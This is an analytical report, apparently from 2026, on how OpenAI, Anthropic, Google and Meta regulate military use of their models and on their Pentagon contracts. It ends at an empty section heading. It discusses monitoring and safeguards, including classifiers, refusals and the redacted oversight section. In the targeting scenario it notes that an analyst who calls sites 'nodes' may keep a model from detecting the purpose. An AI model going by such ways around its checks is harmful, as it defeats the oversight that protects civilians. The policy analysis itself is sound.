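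Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. When journalists asked about the change, a spokesperson referred them to a new blog post that didn't mention the old promises, according to Fortune (2025). In that post, *Responsible AI*, senior Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it. They thought democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security, among other aims.

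Google now promises to weigh benefits against risks and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. On 24 September 2026, ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, found similar wording in Google's principles and a commitment to "appropriate human oversight". International law lets states make and use most conventional weapons, so the new promise excludes much less than the old list did.

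### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI banned activities with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that a rewritten policy no longer mentioned the military. The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example of such harm.

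OpenAI first explained the change by saying it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. OpenAI later gave a more specific reason. It was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. According to Army Technology, the company said it had not been clear whether the old policy allowed such work.

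The complaint about the word "military" was reasonable, but OpenAI could have solved the problem with an exception for cyber defence. It also told the public little about the change. In the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI still describes the January 2024 update as an effort to be clearer and give more guidance on particular services, without mentioning the end of the military ban.

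Heidy Khlaaf, who later co-wrote the AI Now Institute's critique of safety frameworks, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasized legal compliance over safety. She pointed out that developing weapons and fighting wars are often lawful, and that language models make errors that could increase civilian casualties.

### Meta's exception for US and allied agencies

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can download them, but users must accept a list of prohibited uses. For Llama 3, Meta prohibits "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

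In November 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors (Clegg, 2024). He described one project in which Oracle used Llama to summarize maintenance documents so that technicians could repair aircraft faster. In another project, closer to combat, Scale AI was adapting Llama to help national security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

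Meta soon extended the offer to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In September 2025, it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union (Kaplan, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*). Meta said it would consider more countries in consultation with the US government.

Meta made these exceptions without removing the ban from its published rules. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, for models released in April 2025, still prohibits military use and espionage. Someone who read only that policy would conclude that the French defence ministry may not use Llama for military work, although Meta has publicly invited France to use it for national security.

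Meta's ban on military use has been hard to enforce. heise online's *Metas Llama is used for military purposes* reports that researchers with close ties to China's military adapted Llama 2 into a chatbot for analysing military data and helping with operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited this, but Meta could not cut off researchers running a downloaded copy. The ban therefore mostly restricted organizations that follow licence terms, such as American defence contractors.

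Any developer of open-weight models has this problem. Mistral, the French company, sees the lack of central control partly as an advantage. It told Axios that businesses using its models can decide how to deploy them and can add the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). A defence ministry can also decide how to deploy the models and whether to add any safety controls.

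### The rules in late 2026

The table compares the public rules of four companies. OpenAI's current policy took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas. Google last changed its generative AI policy on 17 December 2024. The Meta column covers only Llama 4. Meta also has terms for developers who access its models through Meta's servers. It widened these terms from Llama to "Meta Models" in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026).

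| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military use in general | National-security purposes need approval | No general ban | Not mentioned | Banned, with announced exceptions for US and allied agencies |
| Weapons | Bans development, procurement and use | Bans design, production and testing | Not mentioned, but bans content that facilitates violence | Bans uses that fall under US arms-export rules or laws on biological and chemical weapons |
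| Targeting | Not mentioned; separate principles allow some uses | Bans software for targeting, fire control or engagement | Not mentioned | Falls under the military ban |
| Surveillance and intelligence | Bans unauthorized monitoring of individuals; intelligence work needs approval | Bans tracking people without their consent | Bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent | Bans espionage |

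Anthropic has the most detailed rules on weapons. Its earlier text, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) recorded in April, mainly covered making and acquiring weapons and developing ways to deliver them. The November version adds software for targeting and fire control, and it explicitly bans arming drones and other unmanned vehicles. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also prohibits using Claude for "battlefield management", which it lists as a form of surveillance. But Anthropic doesn't exclude any entire industry, so an army could use Claude for payroll.

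OpenAI's October 2025 policy required approval for national security and intelligence work, and the current version also requires it for law enforcement work. The current version refers to OpenAI's separate July 2026 principles for national security partnerships. Under these principles, the company won't support mass domestic surveillance, decisions to use force without appropriate human judgement, or attempts to evade the law or public oversight. The principles don't rule out intelligence operations or offensive military operations.

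OpenAI allows some uses of its models in targeting but promises closer scrutiny of systems that automate much of the process. It says that appropriate human judgement requires people to make informed decisions about what kind of target a system may attack, where, for how long and under what constraints, but not to approve every action. The principles seem to allow a commander to send out drones to destroy tanks in a particular valley over two hours and let the drones choose which tanks to hit. However, OpenAI has agreed to a separate restriction on autonomous weapons in its contract with the Pentagon.

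OpenAI bans mass domestic surveillance, which it defines as a government's surveillance of its own population or other people within its jurisdiction. This particular ban would not apply if a US agency used a model to monitor millions of people in another country.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter. Besides violence and tracking, it prohibits facilitating terrorism and making some automated decisions without human supervision. Google may make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. In its separate rules for cloud customers, Google mentions weapons only in connection with its mapping service, and only where their use would probably break the law.

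### Why a rule can cover less than it seems to

A ban on using AI to cause harm or develop weapons can still allow most military work. For example, an army could use a chatbot to schedule deliveries of ammunition and fuel for an offensive. The offensive depends on those deliveries, but the chatbot neither injures anyone nor helps develop a weapon. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who has studied AI since the 1970s, told The Intercept that OpenAI's 2024 wording might allow this kind of support. She thought it would be disingenuous for a company to help with warfighting systems while claiming not to be involved with weapons, because weapons are part of the same system as command and control.

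Some rules also bind only ordinary customers. OpenAI's list of prohibited uses includes weapons without stating any exceptions, but further down the page OpenAI says it may exempt particular partners from "certain restrictions", which it doesn't specify. It considers who the partner is, what the partner wants to do and what safeguards are in place, and it approves only that use. Anthropic can also agree different restrictions with governments. The public therefore can't learn from these policies what a military may do.

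In February 2026, OpenAI criticized other AI developers for relying on usage policies as their main safeguard in national security work, and claimed that its own agreement with the Pentagon gave better protection.

Other rules depend on a word that the company hasn't defined. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, gives an example from a Pentagon trial of drone swarms. The trial involved a tool that turned spoken commands into digital instructions. She writes that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg in February 2026 that any use of the company's open models in the trial would have to comply with its usage policy.

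The spokesperson's assurance could be true if a weapon is only the drone and its explosives, but false if a weapon includes everything that connects the commander to the explosion, because OpenAI's model was helping to build that larger system. Shoker compares the assurance to Google's 2018 claim that its Project Maven software was "non-offensive".

Anthropic's November wording is better on this point because it bans software "or components" for operating weapons. A voice tool built for a drone swarm would probably count as a component, however the company defines a weapon.

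### Are the policies vague on purpose?

In an essay from late February 2026, Shoker argues that frontier developers have no coherent policies on military use. She says they keep their public rules vague and change them often, which preserves "optionality" for their leaders. She also suspects that companies describe their military work as non-offensive partly to reduce criticism from employees and the public. She wants companies to be much more open with both groups about what they allow.

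Shoker was often asked for feedback on military usage policies at OpenAI, which she left in June 2025. But her essay relies only on public reporting, so it offers no internal evidence of the companies' motives.

Much of Shoker's evidence concerns how quickly the rules can change. OpenAI completely prohibited military use when she joined in 2021 and dropped that ban three years later. She also cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who objected that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons but left open the possibility of supporting them for national defence. Shoker notes that a commitment that depends on reliability may end when the company decides its models have improved, and outsiders may not know how it made that decision.

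She is also sceptical of rules that defer to the law. She argues that governments interpret the law to suit their policies, citing the Bush administration's memos on torture. A promise to allow only lawful uses may therefore let the customer's own lawyers decide much of what is allowed.

The companies' record supports her claim that the rules have been vague and unstable. Her explanation is harder to prove, since a company might use broad language because it can't predict everything people will do with a general-purpose model. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI's spokesperson wouldn't say in 2024 whether the new policy banned all military use, which was a yes-or-no question.

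OpenAI's principles of July 2026 answer some of her criticism. OpenAI acknowledges in them that it may support targeting and offensive operations, which is more candid than a vague promise not to cause harm. The principles still depend heavily on the word "appropriate", which OpenAI expects to clarify case by case. It promises to share the lessons of its decisions within the company, subject to legal and security obligations, but doesn't promise to publish the decisions, so the public may not learn what the principles mean in practice.

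### The companies' case for military work

Companies defend the changes mainly by arguing that democracies need capable AI to protect themselves. In its principles, OpenAI warns that if authoritarian states obtain advanced AI and the United States and its allies do not, the balance of power could shift against democracy and human rights. It also argues that governments can't regulate AI well without access to it. OpenAI stresses that nobody elected it and that decisions about the use of force belong to governments that answer to their people. Clegg similarly argued that American open models should prevail over Chinese ones because the leading models are likely to become a global standard.

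This is a serious argument against refusing to work with armies at all. A company that withheld cyber defence tools from a democracy under attack would not make the world more peaceful. But the argument doesn't show which uses a company should allow once it has accepted an army as a customer. It also applies less well to governments that are not clearly democratic. OpenAI admits that these include some important US allies and partners, and says strategic alignment may matter in those cases but shouldn't decide them by itself.

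Companies also argue that blanket bans block harmless work, and their examples are mostly convincing. Few people would object to DARPA's work on securing software, or to a US Army pilot project described by Kaplan that uses AI and augmented reality to speed up routine repairs. Harmless work is not always easy to separate from support for combat, since a repaired aircraft may return to fighting.

A company can permit harmless military work and still refuse to build weapons. Google's 2018 principles ruled out weapons but allowed search and rescue and veterans' healthcare. Protecting harmless work is a good reason to narrow a ban or add exceptions, but it doesn't explain why Google removed its ban on weapons, because that ban already allowed such work.

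## How are military and intelligence customers treated?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI models under contracts that the public mostly can't read. OpenAI has published parts of its agreement with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The published parts allow every lawful use, and the clause on autonomous weapons adds little to what Pentagon policy already forbids. Anthropic's published exceptions for governments are narrower than the military uses journalists have reported. The public knows even less about the terms Google, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon accepted for classified networks.

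### Do safety frameworks cover models made only for governments?

An AI company can sell a government the same model it sells to everyone else, or a special version that ordinary customers never see. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* doesn't mention such special versions. It requires Anthropic to publish risk reports on all its "publicly deployed" models. Anthropic must also report on models it uses internally if they pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. A version that runs only on an intelligence agency's network isn't clearly "publicly deployed", and Anthropic isn't using it internally.

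Anthropic could answer that a government version is based on a public model whose risks it has already analysed. That answer would be reasonable if the two models differed only in their knowledge of military jargon. It would be less convincing if the government version refused fewer requests, because a risk report has to cover a model's safeguards as well as its abilities. Anthropic may voluntarily include extra models in a report. It may also redact a report to comply with national security restrictions, as long as it discloses that it has done so.

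Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and this internal check seems to cover government sales. However, the policy has no rule on targeting or other military use, so the officer could approve a contract for either without finding a conflict.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a wider scope. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy "externally", which would include deployment to an army. It also applies when OpenAI changes the conditions of a deployment so much that its earlier safety reports no longer fit, so a version with far fewer refusals should need a new assessment. But the main text has no rule for government customers, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies in unclear cases. OpenAI's separate framework for European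 and Californian law also uses "externally" to define its scope.

A government version of a model might pass the assessment easily. OpenAI can justify a release by citing "trust-based access", the claim that the people who get the model won't use it to cause the harm in question. It could readily make that claim about a defence ministry.

### What do Anthropic's published exceptions allow?

Anthropic's usage policy, unlike its safety framework, has an explicit exception for governments. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated 16 March, explains that the company may adapt its limits to an agency's public mission and legal powers, but only if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately reduce the potential harms.

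The page gives one example, foreign intelligence analysis by "carefully selected government entities". An agency could presumably use Claude to search intercepted messages for signs that a neighbouring country is moving troops, even though the ordinary policy bans tracking people without their consent. The bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations would still apply.

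Anthropic considers five things before it adapts the rules for an agency:

- how suitable its models are for the proposed work
- what the agency has the legal authority to do
- how willing the agency is to keep talking to Anthropic
- which safeguards would prevent misuse and limit mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency and its use of AI are under

These questions are sensible, and the last should count against a secret police force that answers to no court or parliament. But Anthropic sets no minimum standard for any of them, and none directly covers how the work could affect people in another country. An agency with clear legal powers and strict parliamentary oversight might still be preparing to attack a neighbour.

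### Claude Gov and AI Safety Level 2

Anthropic also limits the exception to models at AI Safety Level 2. An AI Safety Level is a set of technical and operational safeguards, with higher levels for more dangerous models. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarizes an earlier version of the policy, in which level 2 was the standard for Anthropic's models at the time and level 3 was for models with riskier abilities, such as helping to develop CBRN weapons. Level 3 protections include classifiers and stronger security.

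Anthropic first applied level 3 to Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, and has since applied it to its strongest models. By March 2026, the published exception therefore covered only Anthropic's less capable models.

Anthropic has also built models specifically for national security, called Claude Gov. When it announced them in June 2025, it said that agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using them. Only people working in classified settings had access. Anthropic said the models refused less often when given classified information, better understood intelligence and defence documents, and had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. The announcement gave no safety level, and the help page doesn't mention Claude Gov. If the Claude Gov models of early 2026 were as capable as Anthropic's best public ones, the published exception would not have covered them.

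Reported uses also go beyond the exception. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in its bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". Intelligence analysts help identify targets, but an ordinary reader of the help page would not expect target identification to be allowed under a ban on using weapons.

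Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about only two uses, fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. This suggests Anthropic was willing to allow the Pentagon much more than the help page describes.

### The Pentagon's first contracts with four developers

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. DefenseScoop asked the office whether it had first checked that the companies' models were safe for military work, and found its answers not fully transparent.

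The Intercept later sued for the contract papers and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The Pentagon could brief them on its missions and the threats it faced. In return, the companies would advise on its AI strategy, describe the models they expected to build next and take part in simulated crises.

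The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessments would serve the public better. The Pentagon has good reason to ask developers what might go wrong, since they know their models best, but it would be a mistake to let their forecasts replace independent assessments.

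Jack Poulson, who has written about an OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command, says such deals are hard to follow partly because the Pentagon often buys AI through "other transaction agreements". These fall outside the normal procurement rules, and the Pentagon doesn't have to list them on the government's public spending website.

### What did OpenAI agree with the Department of War?

OpenAI extended its work to classified networks in a contract document dated 27 February 2026. It published extracts the next day and announced extra wording about surveillance on 2 March. According to Newsmax, OpenAI confirmed in May that the agreement was still in force.

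The agreement first allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety and oversight procedures. The remaining clauses limit this permission. OpenAI says they protect three red lines, but two of the clauses are narrower than the red lines themselves.

| OpenAI's public red line | What the published clauses forbid |
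|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | Intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, including with personal data bought from companies |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules |

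OpenAI made the surveillance clause much firmer in March, adding the ban on deliberate tracking after public criticism. The first version barred only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. SiliconANGLE (2026) considered the mention of commercially bought data one of the most important changes, because the government can use location records and similar data to learn a lot about people without a warrant.

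The new clause still covers only intentional surveillance. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked whether the Pentagon's AI contracts allowed incidental surveillance, in which an agency collects Americans' data without targeting them. OpenAI says the Pentagon assured it that military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use its services without a new agreement. That assurance isn't in the contract wording OpenAI published.

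People outside the United States get far less protection. When the Pentagon handles private information for intelligence work, it must follow US law and its own directives, which require only a defined foreign intelligence purpose.

### When does Pentagon policy require human control?

The published weapons clause bars OpenAI's model from directing a weapon only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control over that weapon.

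The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. Warren quotes its requirement that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon must test these weapons in realistic conditions. Senior officials must also approve certain ones before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

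The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and Warren points out that no US law does either. The directive requires human judgment, which isn't necessarily the same as the "human control" in OpenAI's contract. The commander in the earlier example, who sends drones into a valley to destroy tanks, already used her judgment when she set the limits of the attack. The Pentagon could reasonably conclude that its policy doesn't require anyone to control each attack.

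If OpenAI's model then chose which tank each drone should hit, the company could object that the model was directing autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could reply that the contract forbids this only where Pentagon policy requires human control, and that the commander had already met the policy's requirements. The Pentagon would have the better argument under the published wording.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, so its rules on autonomous weapons would not apply to an OpenAI model that broke into another country's air defence network without human direction. Other laws and orders might still require a person to approve the operation.

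OpenAI hasn't published the whole contract, so the unpublished parts could contain a stricter ban. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected the company's red lines. He repeated the red line on autonomous weapons without the condition about human control.

### Does the contract fix today's rules?

The Pentagon can change its directive without a vote in Congress. If Hegseth removed the requirement for human judgment, a company's promise to follow Pentagon policy would seem to weaken too.

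OpenAI says the Pentagon must keep to today's rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons even if they later change, because the contract explicitly refers to them as they stand now.

The published text supports this only in part. The sentence requiring rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, so a court could well decide that the Pentagon had promised to follow that version's testing rules. The sentence on human control gives no date, so "law, regulation, or Department policy" there could mean the policy at signing or at the time of an attack. The surveillance clauses name particular laws but also refer to "applicable law", which lawyers would often read as the law in force at the time.

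OpenAI may have secured a clearer promise in an unpublished part of the contract. Even then, the company would only have locked in the 2023 directive, which allows autonomous weapons. OpenAI's answer is useful protection against a future government loosening the rules, but it doesn't ban these weapons.

### Cloud servers, the safety stack and cleared staff

OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as legal wording. It provides its models only through the cloud, so they run on servers in data centres and not on computers inside drones or other weapons. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board.

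This restriction is a real obstacle, because a drone that depends on a distant server becomes much less useful when an enemy jams its radio link. However, a model in the cloud could choose the targets before the drones take off, or send them orders over a connection that the enemy hasn't jammed. The restriction also applies only to models under this contract, not to the open-weight models that OpenAI has already published.

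OpenAI says it keeps full control of the safety stack and will not provide a model without its safeguards. It can run classifiers and update them when it finds a new problem. These controls could be more useful than a contract clause because they can block a request before anyone acts on the answer.

Documents released to The Intercept have raised doubts about how often the Pentagon would accept refusals. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that an updated contract included a request for a version of OpenAI's AI with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had accepted a contract update with the same number.

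OpenAI told Biddle that the document was an early draft, that the company had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Intercept had asked the government only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later.

The papers therefore show that the Pentagon wanted the clause, but they don't prove that OpenAI accepted it. A military has some legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals, since a model that won't discuss explosives can't help a bomb disposal team. But reducing refusals could also remove one of the few safeguards that act when a user makes a request.

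OpenAI describes its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances as another safeguard. According to The Intercept, the February contract allows the company to place engineers in "warfighting support settings", including the regional commands that run US military operations, to help military staff use the system. The same people may therefore have to help them get more out of a model and notice when officers misuse it.

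The contract has a section called "System Oversight", which might explain what these employees can see and whom they can tell. The government redacted the entire section before releasing the contract.

OpenAI can terminate the agreement if the Pentagon breaks it. This would be a powerful response to an obvious violation, but OpenAI would first have to learn about the violation and be willing to lose an important customer. Termination also doesn't help when the contract allows a use that OpenAI dislikes.

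Critics have mainly objected that they can check little of the agreement. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only fragments of it and was asking the public to trust the company. Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, reported similar doubts about the strength of the deal's protections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called the deal "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. Amodei was not a neutral judge, because Anthropic had just lost its place on the classified networks to OpenAI. He also understated the value of the cloud restriction and the classifiers, which could stop some uses that the contract permits.

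### What did OpenAI's principles change in July?

OpenAI published its principles for national security partnerships on 8 July 2026, about four months after the agreement. It says the principles apply to its existing work with the Pentagon and are consistent with the three red lines.

The principles are stricter in some respects than the published contract clauses. OpenAI now says it will not support the use of its models to facilitate war crimes, genocide or other gross violations of international humanitarian law. Its ban on domestic surveillance would also protect a foreign student in Chicago as fully as a citizen.

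OpenAI moved closer to the Pentagon's policy on weapons. In February it promised the public that its technology would not direct autonomous weapons. In July it said it would not support systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization" and limits set by people. The new wording resembles the Pentagon's directive and implies that some autonomous attacks could be acceptable. OpenAI may see this as an explanation of its red line, but a reader of the February promise would reasonably have expected a complete ban.

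The principles are better on how human judgment can fail. OpenAI recognizes that an officer may defer to a model, lack the time to check its work or not understand it well enough to step in. It says it will consider whether a person can exercise real judgment, not only whether someone formally approves the decision. That test would be valuable in a headquarters where an officer has 30 seconds to review each target.

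OpenAI also wants government overseers to have access to high-risk systems, with audit logs or classifiers where needed. It accepts that it may have limited visibility into some sensitive work. This is more modest than its claim in February that it would be able to "independently verify" that nobody had crossed its red lines.

The Pentagon has not publicly agreed to these principles. OpenAI can use them to refuse new work, or to narrow or end a partnership after sustained problems. OpenAI would need either a right under the existing contract or the Pentagon's consent to stop a use that the contract allows.

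### What terms did the other companies accept?

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put more companies' AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) lists SpaceX (which owns xAI, the maker of the Grok models), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Decoder adds Oracle. The agreements are for "lawful operational use", the kind of broad permission that Anthropic had refused to accept without exceptions for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

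OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, and The Decoder presumes that the other seven accepted them, but there is little evidence that they did. Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements and an explanation of any differences. According to Newsmax, a person familiar with one of the agreements told reporters that it calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and that it requires the Pentagon to respect constitutional rights. The person didn't name the company.

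The released papers on Google mostly concern its 2025 prototype contract. Google agreed to brief the Pentagon on how US adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on using AI responsibly. The Intercept found no "System Oversight" section in the papers on Google or xAI. Those companies' classified work may still be subject to oversight, because the government had released only OpenAI's contract for classified networks when The Intercept published.

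xAI had reached an earlier deal with the Pentagon in February. The Greek newspaper article To Vima's *ΗΠΑ* (2026) reports that the deal allowed the military to use its tools in any lawful context, as OpenAI's did. It also reports that many of the companies have said the military won't use their tools for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A company can say this because its contract forbids those uses or because the Pentagon has told it that it has no such plans. Only the first would give the company a right to object.

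Microsoft and Amazon had worked on classified systems for years before the announcement. Newsmax reports that it wasn't clear whether the new agreements changed much for them. Both companies sell computing services as well as AI models, so their contracts may concern servers as much as model capabilities.

Nvidia and Reflection are newer to this work, and the Pentagon chose them partly because they develop open models. If the military runs an open model on its own computers, it will not have the company-run safety stack that OpenAI considers central to its protections.

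Much military use of AI is more ordinary. The Pentagon runs a general AI portal, GenAI.mil, and Warren cites its claim that more than 1.3 million employees used the portal within five months. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported the addition of Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August.

### Agreements with other governments

When OpenAI announced its trusted access partnerships with allied governments, it didn't publish the terms. Anthropic's exceptions are open to "government customers" in general, and nothing on its help page restricts them to the United States.

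OpenAI's principles would be easier to use abroad than its Pentagon contract, because the principles' ban on domestic surveillance applies in any country. The contract protects US persons and refers to US laws and directives, which would mean little in an agreement with the Polish army, for example.

The weapons clause forbids autonomous attacks only where the customer's own rules require human control. A company that copied it into a foreign contract would have to be especially careful, because the clause would not restrict autonomous attacks by an army with no such rules.

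### An analyst asks for a ranked list of targets

Suppose an analyst at a US regional command asks an OpenAI model on a classified network to rank 40 sites in an enemy country by how much losing each one would weaken the enemy's air defences. The model ranks a communications building third, but the file on that building is out of date, and half of the building is now a school.

OpenAI doesn't consult its safety framework each time someone types a question, so the framework would not catch the analyst's request. The contract would probably allow the request, because the analyst has a lawful purpose and the model isn't directing a weapon. The directive on autonomous weapons doesn't apply, since a person will decide whether to attack.

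OpenAI could have raised concerns earlier, when the military proposed using its model for targeting. OpenAI promises closer scrutiny of such systems, and as part of that it could have asked how old the files were and how long officers would have to check each result. But that review would cover the system as a whole, and the reviewers would not see this list.

The model is the first layer to receive the request. It could refuse, or it could rank the sites and warn that some of the files are several years old. Ranking them with the warning would be more useful, because OpenAI permits some targeting work and a model that refused all of it would be useless for it. But if the analyst calls the sites "nodes" and leaves out the word "attack", the model may not detect what the ranking is for.

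Classifiers might flag the conversation for review because it is about targeting, but they can't detect that children now use the building, because that fact isn't in the text.

OpenAI's cleared staff might see the flagged conversation, depending on what the redacted oversight section allows, but its other employees probably couldn't. Cleared staff who see it can question the ranking or ask the command to check its files, though they are unlikely to have better intelligence about the building than the analyst does.

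The commander and her lawyers have the best chance of preventing the strike and the legal responsibility to do so. They can order new photographs, compare the site with a list of schools or remove it from the plan. But if they receive 40 recommendations at once and the model has usually been right, they may check the first few carefully and approve the rest.

When another company supplies the model, the developer might see even less of how it is used. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir, a defence contractor whose Maven platform gives the military access to AI tools, according to To Vima. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he didn't know. The developer of an open model would normally see none of its use.

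Now suppose the command connects the ranking directly to a group of armed drones, which attack the first five sites without human approval. OpenAI's red line on autonomous weapons becomes relevant, as does the question of whether Pentagon policy requires human control. But the analyst's prompt may be the same as before. Unless OpenAI knows what the military has connected to its model, neither the model nor the classifiers can distinguish a list going to a commander from one going to the drones.

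## What happens when a government rejects a company's limits?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In response, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and excluded it from military work. A California judge ruled in August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different law, and that designation is still in force. Anthropic kept its limits at considerable cost, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

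### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon started using the Claude Gov models in March 2025. The fullest account of what followed is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, much more than its public help page indicates. The policy had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

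Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these bans and couldn't see how the Pentagon used its models. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitoring system couldn't block anything.

At first the Pentagon didn't treat the bans as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company its two-year contract worth up to $200 million.

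That September, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's summary of Anthropic's later court petition. The two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

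From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that lawmakers had written the existing surveillance rules without AI in mind. For example, an agency that lawfully bought millions of location records might once have lacked the staff to study them, but a model could go through them all.

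A military operation caused further mistrust. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, whom he didn't name, had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to this use, and Michael didn't identify any attempt to stop it.

### The last week of February 2026

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

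Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but allowed six months for those that needed time to replace it, such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped military suppliers from buying Claude subscriptions even for work unrelated to their military contracts. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

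Other agencies quickly complied. The Treasury stopped using Claude, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its classifier for questions about nuclear weapons, sent the company stop-work orders.

Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Yet on the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and told him he thought they were "very close".

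### Two statutes and two courts

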